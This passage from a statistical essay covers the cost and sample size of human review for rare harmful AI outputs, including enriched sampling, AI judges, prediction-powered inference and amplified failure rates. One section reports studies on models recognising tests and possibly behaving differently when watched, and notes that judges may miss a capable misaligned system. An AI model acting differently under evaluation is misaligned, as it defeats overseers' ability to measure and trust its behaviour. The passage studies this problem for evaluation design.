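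### Harms that do not show in a single output

If reviewers cannot see a harm in the output, their sensitivity to it (Se) is zero, and the upper bound of 3/(n × Se) sets no limit on the harm rate, however many outputs (n) they read. Planting known harms does not reveal the problem, because developers can plant only harms they recognise.

Some harms appear only after an output has been judged. Financial advice can look reasonable and lose money a year later, and a program can work until an attacker finds its weak point. To catch these cases, developers have to follow up after people have used the outputs. A test before release can miss them, and Broadwater says that repeated sampling of fixed prompts does not model long-term drift, changes in user behavior, or an agent's memory.

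Other harms are spread over many outputs. If a system recommends one of two equally good suppliers 52% of the time, no single recommendation is harmful. Reviewers could detect this bias with about 3,900 outputs, at 80% power in a one-sided test, but only if they record which supplier each output recommends. Reviewers who record only whether each output is harmful will miss the bias, however many outputs they check. Several harmless answers may also combine into dangerous instructions, so reviewers need to see all of one user's requests.

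A larger sample also cannot make up for reviewers' lack of expertise. A reviewer who does not know chemistry cannot tell whether a synthesis would work. Experts or laboratory tests may be able to tell, but even they could fail with very capable systems. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently strong misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that AI judges fail to detect. The same concern applies to human reviewers.

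### Systems that recognise a test

A system that can tell when developers are testing it may behave differently in real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. They measured how often a model rated a random test as more likely to be a test than a random real conversation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5, and the newest model from each of three leading companies outscored that company's older ones. Li and colleagues note that this could bias a test in either direction, since a model might behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it treats the situation as a simulation without consequences.

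A model that can recognise a test does not necessarily behave differently in one, and the evidence on whether models do is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. A model behaved covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being in a test, and less often when they added such reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a different result for open-weight reasoning models: adding or removing statements about being in a test had at most small effects on their answers. It also cites evidence that knowledge about tests may make models behave more safely even when they never mention it.

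The effect on a clean sample can be large. Suppose a system never causes harm when it recognises a test, and recognises a share d of the prompts in the sample. The upper bound on the harm rate in real use is then about

3/(n × (1 − d)).

At d = 0.9, certifying a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 takes about 30,000 clean judgments instead of 2,995. At d = 1, no number is enough. Kaur describes a case where the system concludes it is being tested and then follows one strategy throughout. All the outputs depend on that one decision, so further prompts of the same kind add very little evidence.

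Developers also cannot measure d by reading what a model writes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model mentions being tested in safety tests and in real use. A higher rate in the tests suggests that they look artificial, but the report cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Prompts from real use make tests harder for models to recognise. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, models showed signs of recognising a test about as often as in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests. Developers can also review outputs from real use after release, when there is no test to recognise, but by then any harm has already reached users.

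## What does the review cost?

More prompts, second readings and planted harms make a review more reliable, but they all take reviewers' time. The wage bill for a review is

cost = J·k·(t/60)·w/u + J·f·(t₂/60)·w₂.

J is the total number of outputs in both arms, k is the number of reviewers per output, t is the minutes per judgment, w is the hourly pay, and u is the share of the paid work that developers can use. The second term covers re-examination, where f is the share of outputs that reviewers flag, and t₂ and w₂ are the minutes and hourly pay for a second reading. Recruitment, training and management cost extra.

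In the running example, J is 74,000. If each output takes one accurate reviewer two minutes, the comparison takes about 2,470 hours, or $49,000 at $20 an hour. For harms a hundred times rarer, it takes about 247,000 hours and $4.9 million.

Reviewers' mistakes change these figures more than their pay does. If reviewers catch 80% of harmful outputs and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones, reading each output once would take 1.66 million judgments and cost about $1.1 million. Having an expert reread the flagged outputs would reduce this to about 114,000 first readings, costing $76,000, and 1,200 second readings, costing $20,000. This assumes the expert is paid $100 an hour, spends ten minutes on each flagged output, catches 95% of the harmful ones and makes mistakes independently of the first reviewer.

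### Pay and reading time

Crowd workers on Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies, earn about $10 to $12 an hour. *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, paid them $10, and *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) paid Prolific's recommended rate of $12. Trained annotators in China can cost less. *TRACER* (2026) paid 50 yuan an hour, about $7, to people with roughly a year's experience, and *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) paid $8.53 to $9.18 an hour in Beijing.

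*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) uses $20 an hour for trained moderators in the United States. Facebook set minimum rates of $18 to $22 an hour for its US moderators in 2019, depending on the city. Pay for domain experts is harder to estimate. *SafeTutors* paid doctoral students $15 an hour, but a doctor or security engineer would probably charge several times as much, so the calculations below assume $100 an hour for experts.

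A low hourly rate can be misleading if much of the work is unusable. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowd workers judged whether "they" referred to one person or several, for $40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers discarded the work of 23 of the 41 workers, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Local students, recruited more carefully, cost $68.75.

Reading time varies much more than pay. The pronoun examples took one to two hours per 100, or about a minute each. *SafeTutors* reports 2.5 minutes for a single answer and 6 for a conversation. *Counsel* (2026) reports about 20 minutes per AI agent transcript on one benchmark and 30 on another that involved code. Its annotators were checking errors that an AI judge had already marked, so finding errors unaided could take longer.

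Careful labelling of transcripts takes even more time. *MAADBench* (2026) describes a dataset in which one person spent an average of 35 minutes on each transcript and four others then checked it for 20 minutes each, a total of 115 minutes per transcript. Another dataset took 84.3 hours for 184 transcripts, or 27.5 minutes each.

| Material | Minutes of work per output | Hours for 74,000 outputs |
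|---|---|---|
| Social media post | 0.6 | 740 |
| Short answer | 2 | 2,470 |
| Conversation | 6 | 7,400 |
| Agent transcript, one reader | 25 | 30,800 |
| Agent transcript, one reader and four checkers | 115 | 142,000 |

### When direct review becomes too expensive

Detecting a doubling takes about 74/p judgments in all, where p is the harm rate under the looser setting. Certifying a tolerance of p takes about 3/p clean judgments. If each judgment costs c, a budget of B is enough to detect a doubling when the looser setting's harm rate is at least 74c/B, or to certify a tolerance as low as 3c/B. The table uses a budget of $1 million.

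| Reviewer and material | Cost per judgment | Cost of the running comparison | Lowest harm rate for a comparison | Lowest tolerance for certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd worker, short answer | $0.40 | $30,000 | 1 in 34,000 | 1 in 830,000 |
| Trained moderator, short answer | $0.67 | $49,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Domain expert, short answer | $3.33 | $247,000 | 1 in 4,100 | 1 in 100,000 |
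| Trained moderator, agent transcript | $8.33 | $617,000 | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Domain expert, agent transcript | $41.67 | $3.1 million | 1 in 320 | 1 in 8,000 |

With ten times the budget, developers could review for harms that are ten times rarer. These limits are optimistic because they assume perfect reviewers. At a harm rate of 1 in 20,000, reviewers with 99.99% specificity would still raise two false alarms for every harmful output. Experts reading agent transcripts could not complete even the running comparison within the budget.

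### A large review of hate speech

Tonneau and colleagues hired 36 people to label 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022. Three people read each tweet, which produced 1.6 million labels. On average across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful and 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000, were violent hate speech. At 100 tweets an hour, the labeling would have taken about 16,000 hours. The annotators earned $5 to $24 an hour, so their wages would have totaled roughly $80,000 to $380,000.

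Even this much data was too little for some comparisons to detect small differences. The researchers found no sign that Twitter removed violent hate speech more often than other hate speech. But hateful tweets are rare, so the test could detect only a large difference, and the researchers do not treat the result as proof that the removal rates were the same.

They then simulated how many moderators Twitter would have needed. In the simulation, an AI model scores every tweet, and moderators read those that look most hateful and have attracted the most attention. Each moderator reads 100 tweets an hour for eight hours, and three moderators read each tweet, so one position covers about 267 tweets a day. Preventing 80% of users' exposure to hate speech in the eight languages would take 21,665 positions, staffed every day of the year. Wages would total about $400 million, or 7.9% of Twitter's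 2021 revenue.

| Moderators per tweet | Tweets per hour | Positions | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 21,665 | 7.9% |
| 3 | 200 | 10,832 | 4.0% |
| 1 | 100 | 7,222 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 200 | 3,611 | 1.3% |

Tonneau and colleagues assume three moderators per tweet, which they consider more than platforms typically use, so this assumption probably makes their cost estimate too high. But they leave out management and training, and they assume that moderators recognise every hateful tweet they read and remove it before it spreads. They conclude that such moderation is affordable. For English alone it would cost about 1.3% of revenue, while the maximum fine under Britain's Online Safety Act is 10%.

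Measuring a harm rate takes far less work than removing the harm. Each position in the simulation provides 2,920 hours of work a year, more than the running comparison takes at two minutes per output. The comparison for harms a hundred times rarer would need only about 85 such positions for a year.

### The cost to reviewers

Reviewers' wages do not account for all the harm the work can do to them. *LLM Harms* (2025), a review of research on language models, cites clinical psychologists who found symptoms resembling post-traumatic stress disorder in people who label graphic or hateful text. It also cites an estimate that annotators and people who rate AI answers earn a median of $2.10 an hour worldwide. A review paid at that rate would look cheap partly because its price leaves out the harm to reviewers.

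In the running example, a random sample exposes reviewers to only about 55 harmful outputs, but planting known harms could add thousands. Developers could plant milder examples, but these might not help reviewers recognise the worst ones.

Tonneau and colleagues screened their annotators, warned them about the material and allowed them to withdraw. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* reports that its annotators had weekends off and regular in-person meetings to reduce stress. Developers should budget for such protections. If reviewers read harmful material for only four hours of a paid eight-hour day, each judgment costs twice as much.

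### What is a review worth?

A review is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. Suppose the system will produce 10 million outputs before its developers next revise the setting. Moving from the top 2% to the top 1% makes each output worth 2 cents more, a gain of $200,000. If the move also doubles the harm rate, it causes 5,000 more harmful outputs, which at $200 each cost $1 million, for a net loss of $800,000.

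The loss ratio L is the cost of releasing an unsafe setting divided by the cost of rejecting a safe one. Here it is $800,000/$200,000, or 4. Kaur's threshold for the evidence follows from it. Developers should release the setting if the expected loss from releasing it is no greater than the expected loss from rejecting it:

P(unsafe) × L ≤ P(safe).

The odds that the setting is unsafe must therefore be at most 1/L. A review multiplies the prior odds O by its likelihood ratio, so that ratio must be no higher than

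τ = 1/(L·O).

If the developers think a doubling and no change are equally likely, O is 1 and τ is 0.25, so a clean sample of 2,771 outputs from the top 1% is enough. Each harmful output doubles the ratio, and offsetting it takes about 1,386 more clean judgments. With 12 harmful outputs, the developers need about 19,400 judgments, almost the same number as in the earlier plan for certifying a tolerance of 1 in 1,000.

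Given the same figures, the developers should spend at most $100,000 on a review. Without a review, they should keep the old setting, because releasing the new one is equally likely to gain $200,000 or lose $800,000. A perfect review would let them release the new setting whenever it is safe, for an average gain of $100,000. The table compares three plans that use accurate moderators at $20 an hour.

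| Plan | Judgments | Cost | Chance of release if harm is unchanged | Chance of release if harm doubles | Average gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release unless a test finds an increase | 74,000 | $49,000 | 95% | 20% | −$34,000 |
| Release if a non-inferiority test succeeds | 56,000 | $37,000 | 80% | 5% | $23,000 |
| Release if the new setting meets a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 | 19,400 | $13,000 | 80% | 5% | $47,000 |

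The first plan costs the most, and it loses money because it releases a harmful setting one time in five. Certification is the best choice here, but it depends on the developers having a fixed tolerance. Certification does not show that the top 1% is as safe as the top 2%.

The prior odds also matter. If the developers think there is only a one-in-ten chance of a doubling, τ is 2.25, so they could release the setting without a review. A review could still be worth up to $80,000, because it might prevent an $800,000 loss.

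If each harmful output costs $20,000 instead of $200, the loss ratio rises from 4 to 499, but the number of clean judgments needed at even odds rises only from 2,771 to about 12,400. Rarity has a larger effect. With a loss ratio of 100 and even odds, meeting Kaur's threshold takes 915 clean judgments at a harm rate of 1 in 100 and 92,097 at 1 in 10,000. At 67 cents each, the judgments cost about $600 and $61,000, respectively.

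Rejecting a safe system can also do harm beyond lost revenue. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) argues that keeping self-driving cars off the road until they are nearly flawless could lead to hundreds of thousands of avoidable deaths, because human drivers would keep causing crashes in the meantime.

### Software that must almost never fail

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes the same limit in aviation. It considers a flight system that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, one copy would run for more than 1.1 million years on average before it failed, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years to produce a single failure.

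They also examined two shortcuts. The first was to extrapolate from past improvement. In one program, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98% to 0.08% as testers removed bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement once testers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut was to run several separately written versions of a program and take a vote among their outputs. If versions fail independently, engineers can multiply their failure rates to get a tiny combined rate. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. A review of AI outputs has the same problem when a second reviewer tends to repeat the first one's mistakes.

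Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept a less demanding requirement or give up measuring reliability by experiment. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* also finds that science can justify only relatively modest claims about reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites a 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini on the same limit. It adds that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

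One alternative was to measure the rate of physical failures and use mathematical proof to rule out design errors. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that this is practical only if engineers design the system for it from the start, with few interacting parts. A similar proof for a language model would need a formal definition of a harmful answer, which nobody has. But the q/q′ bound is a more limited proof. If long use has shown that the top 2% setting causes harm less than once in 2,000 outputs, developers can conclude without new judgments that the rate for the top 1% setting cannot exceed 1 in 1,000 on the same kind of prompts.

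### Test-driving autonomous cars

Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death before we could be 95% confident that they were no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

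As with conservatism settings, comparison is much harder than certification. If driverless cars caused 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. For a 5% improvement, they would have to drive 215 billion. A larger fleet would finish sooner but would still have to drive the same total distance. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, notes that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks, and expects widespread use to be the true test.

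Researchers have since compared outcomes that are more common than deaths, such as injuries and insurance claims. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes a study of 7.1 million miles by Waymo's driverless cars, which had 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. By an exact calculation with Kalra and Paddock's injury rate, about 8 million miles would usually be enough to detect an improvement that large, compared with 161 million for a 20% improvement. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Waymo had driven 200 million miles without a human driver by February 2026, still fewer than the 275 million needed to certify the death rate even with no deaths.

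Other researchers use simulators and test tracks. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an open-source driving system this way. The system showed 6 of 14 required skills and crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as an average human driver. Such tests can rule out a poor system before it reaches the road, but it remains difficult to show that one good system is slightly safer than another.

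Kalra and Paddock recommend combining these methods with pilot studies and with regulations that change as evidence arrives. Developers could similarly release a looser conservatism setting to a small share of users first. A pilot takes less of reviewers' time, but users bear more of the risk. If the top 1% setting doubles the harm rate, a pilot of 100,000 outputs causes about 50 additional harms. These cost $10,000 in total at $200 each, or $1 million at $20,000 each.

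## Can reviewers look only where harm is likely?

In the running comparison, people read 74,000 outputs to find about 55 harmful ones. They would find more for the same effort if an AI judge (a language model or a smaller classifier that labels outputs) scored every output first and people mostly read the suspicious ones. Statisticians call this enriched sampling. Developers can still estimate the harm rate, as long as every output has a known chance of reaching a human reviewer.

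### How enriched sampling works

Suppose the system produces 100,000 outputs at the top 1% setting, of which 100 are harmful. The AI judge flags 1,000 outputs, including 80 of the harmful ones, and passes the other 99,000. People read all the flagged outputs and a random 1 in 20 of the passed ones, which is 4,950. Among these they should expect to find one of the 20 harmful outputs that the judge missed. Each harmful output then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of being read:

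harmful outputs = 80 × 1 + 1 × 20 = 100, so harm rate = 100/100,000 = 0.001.

Without the weights, 81 harmful outputs in 5,950 would give an estimated harm rate of 1.4%, about 14 times too high. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, needed the same correction. Scripts appeared in 11.5% of all add-ons but in 40% of those sampled, so a sampled add-on with a script should have a weight of 0.115/0.40, or 0.29, and one without should have a weight of 0.885/0.60, or 1.48.

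The weighted estimate is right on average, but it moves in steps of 20 harmful outputs. Reviewers have a 36% chance of finding no harm among the passed outputs, in which case the estimate is too low, at about 0.0008. The standard error is about 22% of the true rate. A simple random sample would need about 20,800 judgments to be as precise, so enriched sampling cuts the number of judgments by a factor of 3.5.

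The saving depends mostly on the judge's sensitivity, Se. If the judge flags a share f of outputs, and people read all of those and 1 in w of the rest, the number of judgments needed for a given precision is multiplied by

[Se + (1 − Se)·w] × [f + (1 − f)/w].

The first bracket is the extra chance variation that the weights cause, and the second is the share of outputs that people read. The table uses the best value of w for a judge that flags 1% of outputs and assumes that people make no mistakes.

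| Judge's sensitivity | Passed outputs that people read | Saving in human judgments | Human judgments per arm, running comparison | Outputs the judge scores per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 10 | 1.7 times | 22,000 | 203,000 |
| 80% | 1 in 20 | 3.5 times | 10,600 | 178,000 |
| 95% | 1 in 43 | 10 times | 3,800 | 115,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 99 | 25 times | 1,500 | 73,000 |

Even if the judge raises no false alarms, enriched sampling can reduce the number of human judgments by at most a factor of 1/(1 − Se), where Se is the judge's sensitivity. At 80% sensitivity, that limit is 5. The reduction is small if the judge flags too many outputs, even if it is sensitive. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter at Google that caught 95.1% of violations and let people skip 41.5% of a review queue. If a judge had to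 flag the other 58.5% of outputs to reach that sensitivity, enriched sampling would reduce the number of human judgments by only about a fifth.

Scoring more outputs also costs money, but Thomas and colleagues estimate that a human label costs roughly 100 times as much as an AI label. At that ratio and 67 cents per human judgment, the running comparison with a judge of 80% sensitivity would cost about $16,500 instead of $49,000, plus the cost of generating almost five times as many outputs.

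### A system in daily use

Pinterest, an image-sharing site, has used enriched sampling for over a year to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, explain that each item's chance of selection is proportional to

views × (risk score^γ + ε).

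A larger γ puts more high-risk items in the sample, and the small constant ε gives low-scoring items some chance of being selected. With γ at 1, samples in three policy areas contained 6 to 11.4 times as many violations as samples based on views alone.

Stronger enrichment narrows the confidence interval only up to a point. In a simulation where 0.5% of items broke the rules, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%, as much as collecting about 3.4 times as many labels would. Compared with γ = 1, the interval was about 15% narrower at γ = 2 but 2.9 times as wide at γ = 4, because a few violations with low scores carried very large weights. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk score less accurate, the estimates stayed unbiased but the intervals widened by up to 63%, so a poor score means more labels are needed for the same precision.

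A language model produces most of Pinterest's labels, and people check a random subsample, so the enrichment mainly reduces the number of AI labels needed. Labelling mistakes are also a more serious problem than mistakes in the risk score. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable content, about half of the measured violations are false.

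Human reviewers cause the same problem, and the weights make it worse. In the running example, a reviewer with 99% specificity would wrongly flag about 50 of the 4,950 passed outputs. At a weight of 20 each, these would add about 990 harmful outputs to the estimate, when the true total is 100. If a second reading raised specificity to 99.99%, it would reduce the 990 to about 10. Developers should therefore have someone re-examine every output that the AI judge passed and a person flagged.

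The way labels are divided among groups also matters. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) grouped a model's exam answers by the model's stated confidence. With 200 human labels, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when every group received the same number of labels, and 2.46 when larger groups received more. A simple random sample would have given about 2.8, so equal allocation was worse than not grouping the answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) forms groups of equal size from an AI judge's confidence scores. Such groups are too broad for rare harms, because with ten groups and a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, at most 1% of the outputs in any group can be harmful.

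### What the judge passes

It is tempting to read only the flagged outputs. But if nobody reads any of the outputs that the judge passed, the review provides no upper bound on the harm among them. If people read m passed outputs and find no harm, the rule of three gives a bound of about 3/m for that group. Suppose the developers want to certify the top 2% setting at a tolerance of 1 in 1,000. The judge scores 100,000 outputs, and people find 40 harmful ones among those it flags. The upper bound on the overall harm rate is then about

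0.0004 + 3/m,

treating the first figure as exact. To bring this down to 0.001, people must read about 5,000 passed outputs and find no harm, in addition to about 1,000 flagged ones. If 10 harmful outputs slipped past the judge, the chance of that is 61%. A random sample of similar size, 6,294 judgments with up to two harmful outputs allowed, has a 39% chance of certifying the setting. The judge helps, but m cannot fall below about 3,000 for this tolerance, even if the judge catches every harmful output.

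Independent evidence of the judge's sensitivity removes this minimum. If the developers knew that the judge catches at least 80% of harmful outputs, the 40 it caught would imply no more than about 50 in all. They could then certify the setting after reading only the 1,000 flagged outputs, whereas random sampling takes 19,400 judgments to give a four-in-five chance of certification.

Harmful outputs that the judge found are no evidence of its sensitivity, because it caught all of them by definition. The developers need harmful outputs from another source. If the judge flags all k of these outputs, the 95% lower limit on its sensitivity is 0.05^(1/k). The last column of the table shows how many random outputs people would have to read, on average, to find k harmful ones at the top 1% setting.

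| Sensitivity to establish | Harmful outputs needed, all flagged by the judge | Random outputs to read |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 14,000 |
| 90% | 29 | 29,000 |
| 95% | 59 | 59,000 |
| 99% | 299 | 299,000 |

Establishing a sensitivity of 80% in this way takes most of the human judgments that the judge saves in a single certification. It is more worthwhile if the developers use the same judge for many reviews, but they then have to assume that its sensitivity does not change when the setting or the prompts do. Testing the judge on harmful outputs that people write or collect on purpose takes much less work, but it provides evidence only about harms of those kinds.

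### Correcting the judge's labels

Developers can let the AI judge label every output and correct the total for its mistakes, instead of having people read the flagged outputs. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a certification test. People and the judge both label a small dataset, and the judge alone labels a much larger one. Comparing the two sets of labels on the small dataset gives estimates of the judge's sensitivity and its false-alarm rate, F (1 minus specificity).

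The test then uses the earlier formula for the flagged rate to find how often the judge would flag outputs from a system exactly at the tolerance T:

f₀ = T·Se + (1 − T)·F.

A flagged rate just below f₀ could be due to chance, so the test requires a lower one. For a 5% risk of certifying an unsafe system, the cutoff is

f₀ − 1.645 × √[f₀(1 − f₀)/N + T²·Se(1 − Se)/m + (1 − T)²·F(1 − F)/r].

N is the number of outputs in the large dataset, and m and r are the numbers of harmful and harmless outputs in the small one. The three terms under the root correspond to those in the earlier variance formula for a corrected harm rate.

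The paper's main illustration uses a tolerance of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 AI labels. If the judge has 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate, and 25 of the 100 human-labelled outputs are harmful, then f₀ is 30% and the cutoff is 25%. A system with a true harm rate of about 19% would then pass half the time. With the human labels alone, a system would pass only if people found 17 or fewer harmful outputs in 100, so the AI labels help slightly. Adding more AI labels would barely help, because they would shrink only the first term, which is about 2% of the total variance.

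Feng and colleagues also derive a rule for when the test has more power than human labels alone. If the true harm rate is p and both datasets are large, it does so when

(Se − F)² > [T²·Se(1 − Se)/p + (1 − T)²·F(1 − F)/(1 − p)] / [p(1 − p)].

In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and a chatbot's answers, the test kept wrong certifications to about 5%. It outperformed using human labels alone when the judge was accurate, and did better when the system under test was weaker. Combining several prompts made the judge more accurate than using one.

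These conditions are favourable because failures were common enough for a small human sample to contain many of them. At a harm rate of 0.001, a random sample of 1,000 outputs contains one harmful output on average and has a 37% chance of containing none, in which case sensitivity can't be estimated. If it contains one, the estimate is either 0% or 100%. Either way, Se(1 − Se) is zero, so the formula gives zero uncertainty for an estimate based on a single output.

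False alarms are an even larger obstacle. With a tolerance of 0.001, a judge with 80% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate would have an f₀ of 1.08%. With 1,000 human labels, the margin for chance is about 0.52 percentage points, so the cutoff is about 0.56%. Even a system that never causes harm would almost always fail, because the judge would flag about 1% of its outputs. The rule gives the same result, since for a true harm rate of 0.0005 its left side is 0.62 and its right side is about 20. A judge with 95% sensitivity would beat human labels alone only if it wrongly flagged fewer than about 1 in 2,800 harmless outputs. A judge with no false alarms would still need a sensitivity above 80%.

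The paper calls its control of wrong certifications a finite-sample guarantee. But the theorem allows an additional error that shrinks with the square root of the number of human-labelled harmful outputs, so with only one such output it guarantees very little. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximations may be inaccurate for rare failures, and suggest exact methods such as the Clopper-Pearson limit.

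Correcting a judge can be inefficient even when failures are common. Choi and colleagues had eight language models judge one another's answers, and compared the number of human labels needed to correct each judge with the number needed to measure accuracy directly. On a set of text questions, correcting the judge took fewer human labels in only 6 of 56 pairings, by a factor of 1.45 at best. On questions with images, it didn't take fewer in any pairing. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but correcting its labels would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly.

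That comparison assumes developers already have correct and incorrect answers to test the judge on, and leaves out the work of finding them. By the same formula, correcting a judge with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity at a harm rate of 0.001 takes 16 times as many human labels as direct review. The two approaches take the same number of labels when the judge wrongly flags about 1 in 1,600 harmless outputs.

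### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a way to combine human and AI labels that does not require estimating sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample, the judge labels both that sample and a much larger one, and the difference between the two on the shared outputs corrects the judge's overall rate. Deng, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *QuEst*, give a general version. For a harm rate, it is

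λ × judge's rate in the large sample + (human rate − λ × judge's rate in the human-labelled sample).

The weight λ controls how much the estimate relies on the judge. Suppose λ is 1 and the judge flags 1.08% of the large sample. Among 1,000 outputs that people also read, the judge flags 12 and people find 2 harmful. The estimate is 1.08% + 0.2% − 1.2%, or 0.08%. If λ is zero, the estimate uses only the human labels.

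In large samples, the method with the best λ is never less precise than human labels alone. In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, it usually had more power than their own test. They still prefer to estimate the judge's error rates because those help developers see what is wrong with a judge and choose a better one. Both methods had much less power than a test given the judge's exact error rates.

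If the large sample is big enough, the share of human judgments saved equals the squared correlation between the judge's labels and human labels. For a judge with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity, this share is the same as the kappa between two reviewers with those error rates. The saving is 69% when 1 output in 10 is harmful, 35% at 1 in 100 and 6% at 1 in 1,000. The running comparison would still take about 35,000 human judgments per arm.

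Enriched sampling with a similar judge saves about 71% of the human judgments, because people read the flagged outputs and can discard the false alarms. Prediction-powered inference saves 6%, because its human sample is random and the false alarms remain as noise. That saving would rise to 71% if the judge's specificity were 99.99%.

Deng and colleagues choose the weight λ from the covariance between the human and AI labels. If the human labels are all "harmless", that covariance is zero, so λ is zero, and so are the estimated harm rate and its standard error. The developers then have to fall back on the rule of three. Choi and colleagues also warn that choosing the weight from few labels can add a lot of uncertainty.

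*QuEst* extends the method from averages to measures of a distribution's tails, such as the average severity of the worst 5% of outputs. That could be useful if reviewers graded each harm's severity, but at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, 98% of the worst 5% would still be harmless. Prediction-powered inference within strata, with more human labels where the judge is less reliable, is probably the best combination for rare harms. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that this allocation saves most when the judge predicts people's ratings well in some strata and poorly in others.

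### Making rare failures common

Other researchers make the system produce a larger share of harmful outputs. Angell and colleagues built unsafe versions of five language models. They computed the average difference between a model's internal activations on unsafe and safe text, then added it to the activations while the model was writing. To keep the unsafe version close to the original, they could blend the two models' probabilities or switch back to the original after the first few words. They then reweighted the outputs to match the original model, just as judgments from one KL setting can be reweighted for use at another.

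The estimates generally matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer outputs. About 500 outputs were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 for a single request. The comparison used 10,000 ordinary outputs per request and left out requests for which none of those outputs were harmful. It therefore provides little evidence on the accuracy of the smallest estimates, some of which were below one in a million.

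The method saves model runs and AI labels, not human judgments, because an AI judge decided which outputs were harmful. People could judge them instead, but with 1,000 outputs for each of the 313 requests, they would have to make 313,000 judgments. A much larger share of the outputs would also be harmful than in an ordinary review. Developers also need access to the model's weights. If the unsafe version rarely produces a kind of harm that the original does, the estimate will usually be too low.

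*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) presents a method for estimating whether further training made failures rarer when two thousand runs of each model typically produce none. The method amplifies a failure until it is common, measures it there, and infers the original rate. The paper also describes a related method that labels outputs from several blends of a model and a less safe variant, then extrapolates the trend in the failure rate back to the original model. This could reduce the number of human judgments needed, but only if the trend continues where nobody has measured it. Gui and colleagues' warning about extrapolating best-of-N curves applies here too.

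Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, searched for prompts that cause failures and left the model unchanged. "Five nines" means being right 99.999% of the time. They created about 100,000 versions of each of nine school mathematics problems by changing names and numbers, and found that failures clustered around particular values. On one problem, 82% of one model's errors occurred when a fraction was 2/7.

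Their program starts with random versions of a problem, notes which ones the model gets wrong, and makes the values in those versions more likely in the next round. After ten rounds, it estimates the overall failure rate by weighting each failure by its original probability divided by its new one. It also draws a fixed share of versions from the original distribution. If that share is 10%, no weight can exceed 10, which protects the estimate against failures in places the search missed. In enriched sampling, reading a random sample of passed outputs gives the same protection.

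The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem when the final answer was a majority vote of 16 attempts. With a vote of 4 attempts on the same problem, the saving was only 6%. Across the 17 combinations of model and problem with the largest votes, the median saving was a factor of about 4.6. Voting removes random errors and leaves systematic ones, which are easier to target. Kim and colleagues note that the method may be no better than random sampling when errors are spread out.

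These figures count model runs, not human judgments, because a computer already had the right answers. If harmful outputs clustered as strongly around certain topics or phrasings, the same search could also save reviewers' time, but people or an AI judge would have to label outputs in every round.

### When the judge shares the score's blind spots

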